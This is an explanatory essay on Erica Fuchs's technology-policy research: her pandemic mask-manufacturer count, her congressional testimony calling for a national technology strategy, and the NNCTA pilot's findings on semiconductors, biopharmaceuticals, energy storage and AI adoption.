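In 2018 Fuchs forecast that the advances then planned in AI would need a new kind of device within about a decade. AI computing has since grown enormously but still runs on silicon. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Grebe (2026) stated that training one leading model can take more computing than all the transistors Intel shipped in one year a decade earlier. The comparison is loose because it sets an amount of calculation against a number of transistors, but it gives an idea of the scale.

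Much of the recent improvement has come from how engineers design whole systems. In 2025, Georgia Tech reported that Nvidia's latest Grace Blackwell chips had 30 times the performance of the previous generation and used half the energy, and attributed this to system design as well as smaller transistors. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes how demand from AI is also driving advances in memory and in optical links, which Fuchs studied in both her offshoring and DARPA research.

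Her forecast has about two years left, but so far it looks too pessimistic about silicon. The case for research on a successor does not depend on her being right about the date. In a brief for the NNCTA, the pilot that Fuchs directed, Thompson argues that shrinking transistors is becoming too difficult and expensive, and reports that China now publishes more than the United States on possible replacements.

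### Unstable support in Portugal

Research on new technologies can take longer than a government stays in office. In *Technology Forgiveness* (2021), Jaime Bonnín Roca, Fuchs and colleagues studied what happens to new technologies when public support is unstable. They compared the adoption of polymer and metal additive manufacturing (3D printing) in Portugal, using archives, 45 interviews in universities, industry and government, and 75 hours of observation.

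Steady public funding can help a technology spread, but a sudden change of policy can deter private investors and even keep the technology from taking hold. Bonnín Roca and colleagues found that the same instability affected polymer and metal printing differently. They call a technology's ability to withstand such changes its "forgiveness". The study covered only two technologies in one country, which is not enough for a general rule, but the result suggests that a government that cannot promise steady funding should consider how well a technology would survive an interruption.

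## Advice to government and the national technology assessment pilot

Until 2020, Fuchs had mostly studied government programs run by others. During the COVID-19 pandemic she began to argue for a new national technology assessment program, and two years later she was directing a pilot of it.

### Counting mask makers

In the first months of the pandemic, the White House based its estimate of how many masks and respirators the country could make on the capacity of five large firms, including 3M and Honeywell. Fuchs, her student Nikhil Kalathil, Valerie Karplus and M. Granger Morgan, a professor in EPP, wanted to know how many manufacturers the estimate left out. Official statistics were too slow to help, because the Census Bureau surveys every factory only once every five years and can take more than two years to publish the results.

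The group used Thomasnet, a website where manufacturers advertise to industrial buyers. Each week a program collected the listings and searched the text for firms that said they made masks, respirators, or the fabric and elastic that go into them. The researchers then checked company websites, financial filings and a business database, and interviewed companies, mainly to find out which had factories in the United States.

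They published the results in December 2020 as *To Respond to the Pandemic, the Government Needs Better Data* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. By mid-November they had confirmed 56 domestic manufacturers, of which 44 made masks or respirators. Only three of the 44 were among the five firms in the White House estimates.

Fuchs later said, in the magazine's podcast *Turning a Policy Idea into a Pilot Project*, that the country had "almost twice the capacity" the government believed it had. The article does not support a figure that precise, because the researchers counted firms and found capacity data for only eight of the 44. The listings also needed a lot of checking, since 185 firms on the site described themselves as makers of hospital-grade masks or respirators.

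The interviews showed why a company's nominal capacity could overstate its actual output. One medium-sized company had imported equipment to make nine million masks a month, but it could not get enough elastic for the ear loops. The elastic had to be latex-free, of an exact width, and packed in bags that fit the machines. The only American supplier the company found could not make enough and delivered the elastic on spools, so workers had to unwind it by hand.

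Fuchs and her coauthors asked Congress to have the Department of Commerce collect this kind of data, including information on what was holding firms back. They wanted the program to end when the pandemic did.

### From masks to a national strategy

The government then asked whether the group could do the same for semiconductors, because a shortage of chips was holding up car production. Fuchs recalls in the podcast that the engineers on her team thought this was the wrong question. Manufacturers had tailored each chip design to a single production line, so a factory with spare capacity could not make another factory's chips. The team advised the government to look for features that designs could share. The team's policy brief went from the White House's economic advisers to its science and security staff, and then to the Departments of Defense and Commerce.

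Fuchs presented the mask research to the trade subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee in 2020. On June 9, 2021, she testified again, at a House Science subcommittee hearing called "Building Regional Innovation Economies". According to the House transcript, she argued that each federal agency has a single mission, while an investment in technology affects security, the economy and social welfare at the same time. She therefore asked for a permanent "nimble entity" responsible for national technology strategy, with a strong team of analysts.

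She also urged Congress to build for the future instead of restoring what the country had lost. She said that supporting today's ordinary chips might matter far less than leading in the devices that future computing, including AI, would need. She made a similar case for infrastructure, saying that if the government bought modern electric grids and broadband networks, the work could train people and firms that might later move into manufacturing. Some of the firms her group had studied during the pandemic had moved into manufacturing from distributing garbage or constructing buildings.

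Her third testimony was to the Senate Banking Committee on March 22, 2022. She opened with the story of a medical supplier that could not reach its full capacity, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Fuchs gives testimony before Senate Banking Committee* (2022). She also called for analysis that would serve several agencies' missions at once.

Between the hearings, she outlined the new institution. *What a National Technology Strategy Is*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in September 2021, called for an agency to promote innovation that would bring security, prosperity, jobs and health. *Why We Need an Agency for National Technology Strategy*, in *Boston Review*, proposed $3.5 billion for seed funding, equal to DARPA's yearly budget, and a staff of 100 program managers and about 100 analysts. She wanted the agency to have enough money to influence others, but not so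 much that it could ignore them.

Fuchs (2022) next proposed a more modest version in *Building the Analytic Capacity to Support Critical Technology Strategy*, written for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution. The paper described a program that would analyze investments for the rest of the government. She called it "a small but important tweak" to the existing system.

In the proposal, Fuchs starts from a definition in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1990, under which a technology is critical if the country must develop it for its long-term security or prosperity. She adds social well-being, such as health, to those goals. She also distinguishes knowing how to make a product from being able to get it. For a new kind of vaccine, knowing how to make it matters most. Masks are simple products, but a country that cannot get them in a pandemic is still in trouble.

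Fuchs explained that earlier lists of critical technologies had little effect because an entry such as "energy storage" does not tell officials what to do. Officials need recommendations such as funding research on cobalt-free batteries and new ways to extract lithium, and helping companies that commercialize them raise capital. She believed that analysts could also find "win-wins", investments that serve several national goals, but acknowledged that she knew of no research, including her own, that had measured the tradeoffs across a broad range of goals.

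House staff put the program into the House version of what became the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funded semiconductor manufacturing and research. A National Academies publication list places a "Critical Technology and Analytics Program Act" beside Fuchs's June 2021 testimony, so a draft may have existed by then. University presidents and Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, signed a letter supporting the program. Negotiators left it out when they reconciled the House and Senate versions.

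### The one-year pilot

The final act still gave the government a similar task. It required the White House to write a national technology strategy every four years. It told a new directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF) to choose up to five national challenges and ten key technologies, and assess how the technologies could help with the challenges. Fuchs thought nobody really knew how to do that. Erwin Gianchandani of the NSF suggested she apply to the directorate's open call for proposals, and gave her four weeks.

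Fuchs recruited people for the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA), and her ten-page proposal named 22 lead researchers at 13 universities. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid $4 million for the network, and the money arrived four weeks after she submitted the proposal. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for meetings with people from industry, government and nonprofits. Her co-leads were James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and Dewey Murdick, the director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Four-fifths of the members had never met before.

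Fuchs and her colleagues chose five areas in which to demonstrate different methods. They expected first results in six months, which is very fast for academic research. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *Securing America's Future* (2023) presents the findings. Those outside AI were:

| Area | Main results |
|---|---|
| Global competitiveness | China has the largest share of papers that open new lines of research. Chinese and US scientists also work together more than those of any other two countries, and both countries would publish much less without this. |
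| Semiconductors | Academics abroad increasingly have better access to commercial production lines than those in the US. Some regions chosen for new factories lack workers with the right skills. |
| Biopharmaceuticals | Drug makers rarely adopt production methods that could prevent shortages of generic drugs. The public worries about shortages but seems unaware of problems with quality. |
| Energy storage and critical materials | In simulations of 2030, a shock to lithium or cobalt supplies could leave nearly a million US households unable to buy a new car. More varied suppliers and cobalt-free batteries could prevent this. |

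The finding about Chinese science drew attention because many people assumed that China published more but the United States had more original ideas. The finding is based on patterns in publication data, and the researchers wanted experts in each field to check it. They noted that American patenting rose in the 1980s because inventors had become more likely to apply for patents, not because they were inventing more.

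The semiconductor group also considered the search for a successor to today's silicon devices. It estimated that a successful one could be worth trillions of dollars to the US economy and would cost about $100 million to demonstrate and $1 billion to scale up. Those gains depend on the research succeeding, so the government would have to pay for many attempts.

### Measuring the effects of AI

The AI researchers asked which firms use AI, how it affects productivity and jobs, who works in the field, and whether it helps scientists. Official statistics had historically not recorded which firms invented or adopted AI, so several teams each built their own measure.

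At Carnegie Mellon, the economist Lee Branstetter's team trained algorithms to read US patents and score how closely each one related to AI. The team then matched the patents to the Census Bureau's confidential records on the firms that owned them, so it could compare AI-inventing firms with others and follow individual firms as they patented more. AI invention was associated with 15% to 27% more output per employee and 6% to 8% higher total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor and capital a firm uses. Employment at these firms also grew.

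The researchers could not confirm that AI caused the gains, because firms that are already doing well may be the ones that can afford AI research. Following the same firms over time reduces this problem but does not remove it. The data also did not show which kinds of jobs grew or shrank.

Erik Brynjolfsson's team at Stanford worked with the Census Bureau on a survey of AI use that went to more than 850,000 firms in 2018. Fewer than 6% used any of the AI technologies in the survey. Use was common among firms with over 5,000 employees and concentrated in a few large cities. Firms that used AI tended to grow more afterward, and those that advertised more AI jobs also advertised more jobs of other kinds.

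Murdick's team at CSET identified 54 occupations whose skills are relevant to designing, building or deploying AI, and found that these occupations made up about 9% of US employment in 2019. The definition is broad and includes nontechnical jobs, so the figure does not measure the share of workers who were building AI.

Dashun Wang's team at Northwestern University studied how much each scientific field already used AI and how much more it could use. The team measured current use by searching the field's papers for phrases from AI papers and patents. It estimated potential use by comparing pairs of verbs and nouns in titles, matching what AI can do with what scientists in the field do. Almost every discipline had some areas that benefited substantially, and papers that used AI received more citations. But university course lists showed that the fields where AI mattered most did not teach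 correspondingly more of it. Female scientists and scientists from underrepresented minorities also benefited less from AI.

The NNCTA argued that the measures were more useful together. Some patents never lead to a real invention, and many inventions have no patent. The survey records adoption directly, but it is expensive and did not yet cover enough years to study cause and effect. Job advertisements can show which firms are hiring AI experts. When the teams mapped employment, job advertisements and patents, all three clustered in a few metropolitan areas.

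Based on these results, the network recommended more money for graduate study in AI, easier ways for foreign graduates to stay in the country, and a National AI Research Resource to give academics and start-ups computing power and data.

The AI study's main weakness was that most of its data came from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were in wide use. The network itself listed the lack of timely data as a problem, and Fuchs had criticized the government for the same thing in 2020. Adoption has since changed a great deal. Census figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, show a quarter of US businesses using AI, although the surveys may not define AI use in the same way. Newer evidence on which workers are affected comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that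 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

### A DARPA for analysis

The network recommended a permanent federal program for critical technology assessment, and Fuchs used her research on DARPA to design it. Its program managers would work much as DARPA's do, each covering a field such as AI or semiconductors. Studies would take six months to two years and could cover up to 50 years into the future. A government director would look for problems that cross departments, and a technical director would look for links between fields. Agencies and Congress could share the cost of studies they wanted. Unlike DARPA, the program would avoid high-risk work, because officials would have to rely on the results.

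Members also considered a standing network that elects its own members, like the Jasons, a group of scientists who advise the US government. According to *A Vision for the Future*, a chapter of the 2023 report, they decided against it because such a group might lack the right people for a new problem, and its members would have a reason to protect their own funding.

That concern also applies to the pilot, since researchers funded to do this kind of analysis concluded that the government should fund more of it. The network did have outside reviewers for each area and for the whole report. It also pointed to interest from DARPA, the White House and several departments. The clearest sign of influence is that the Department of Commerce hired Hassan Khan, who had led the semiconductor work, to put its findings into practice.

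Congress does not appear to have created the permanent program. In the podcast, Fuchs said the work needed a home inside government because nobody could keep applying for one-time grants. The CTI at Carnegie Mellon now does similar work, but without the official role she proposed.

### Objections

One objection is that the government already has people who do this. Congress gets analysis from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Congressional Budget Office and the Congressional Research Service, and until 1995 it also had an Office of Technology Assessment. Fuchs answers that departments study technology for their own missions, so nobody is responsible for comparing, for example, the military value of an investment with its effect on jobs. This is a better argument against leaving the work to separate departments than against expanding the GAO, which already serves all of Congress.

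The fate of the Office of Technology Assessment is also a warning. Its reports were well regarded, but too few members of Congress were willing to defend it. The NNCTA noted that the office's studies, unlike those of the GAO and the Congressional Budget Office, were not tied to what taxpayers get for their money. It proposed to address this partly by studying where to spend research funds.

A second objection is that publications and patents, though public, give little information about what factories can produce. The network acknowledged that data on the world's production capacity mostly do not exist, and proposed partnerships with companies to create them. Those companies may have reasons not to share. Fuchs said that during the chip shortage, the government worried that semiconductor firms were not being open about their capacity.

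The risk of picking winners came up at the 2021 hearing when Representative Michael Waltz asked what a national strategy would do. Fuchs replied that she wanted the government to choose the right goals, not the winning technologies. Her example blurs this distinction because she favored new computing devices over today's commodity chips. That is a choice between kinds of technology, though it leaves open which new device to support.

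Better analysis would not settle disagreements about values. A policy that makes the country more secure may put some people out of work, and no model can determine how much that should count. Fuchs accepts this and wants analysts to show legislators the tradeoffs and let them decide. The network also recommended involving unions, consumer groups and business associations, partly because many Americans no longer trust experts.

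### Advisory posts

Fuchs was advising the government well before the pandemic. She took part in the workshop that led to the Advanced Manufacturing Partnership, which brought companies, universities and federal agencies together from 2011. She also took part in the 2016 US-China Innovation Dialogue. She has co-chaired a National Academies committee and served on the White House's trade advisory committee.

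In 2023 she joined the board of the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research center that the government set up under the CHIPS and Science Act. In August 2025 the Department of Commerce announced that it was taking back $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit created to run the center.

In October 2026, her profile listed her as serving on a National Academies standing committee that advises the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. It also listed her as serving on the Polaris Council, a group of outside experts who advise the GAO on science and technology.
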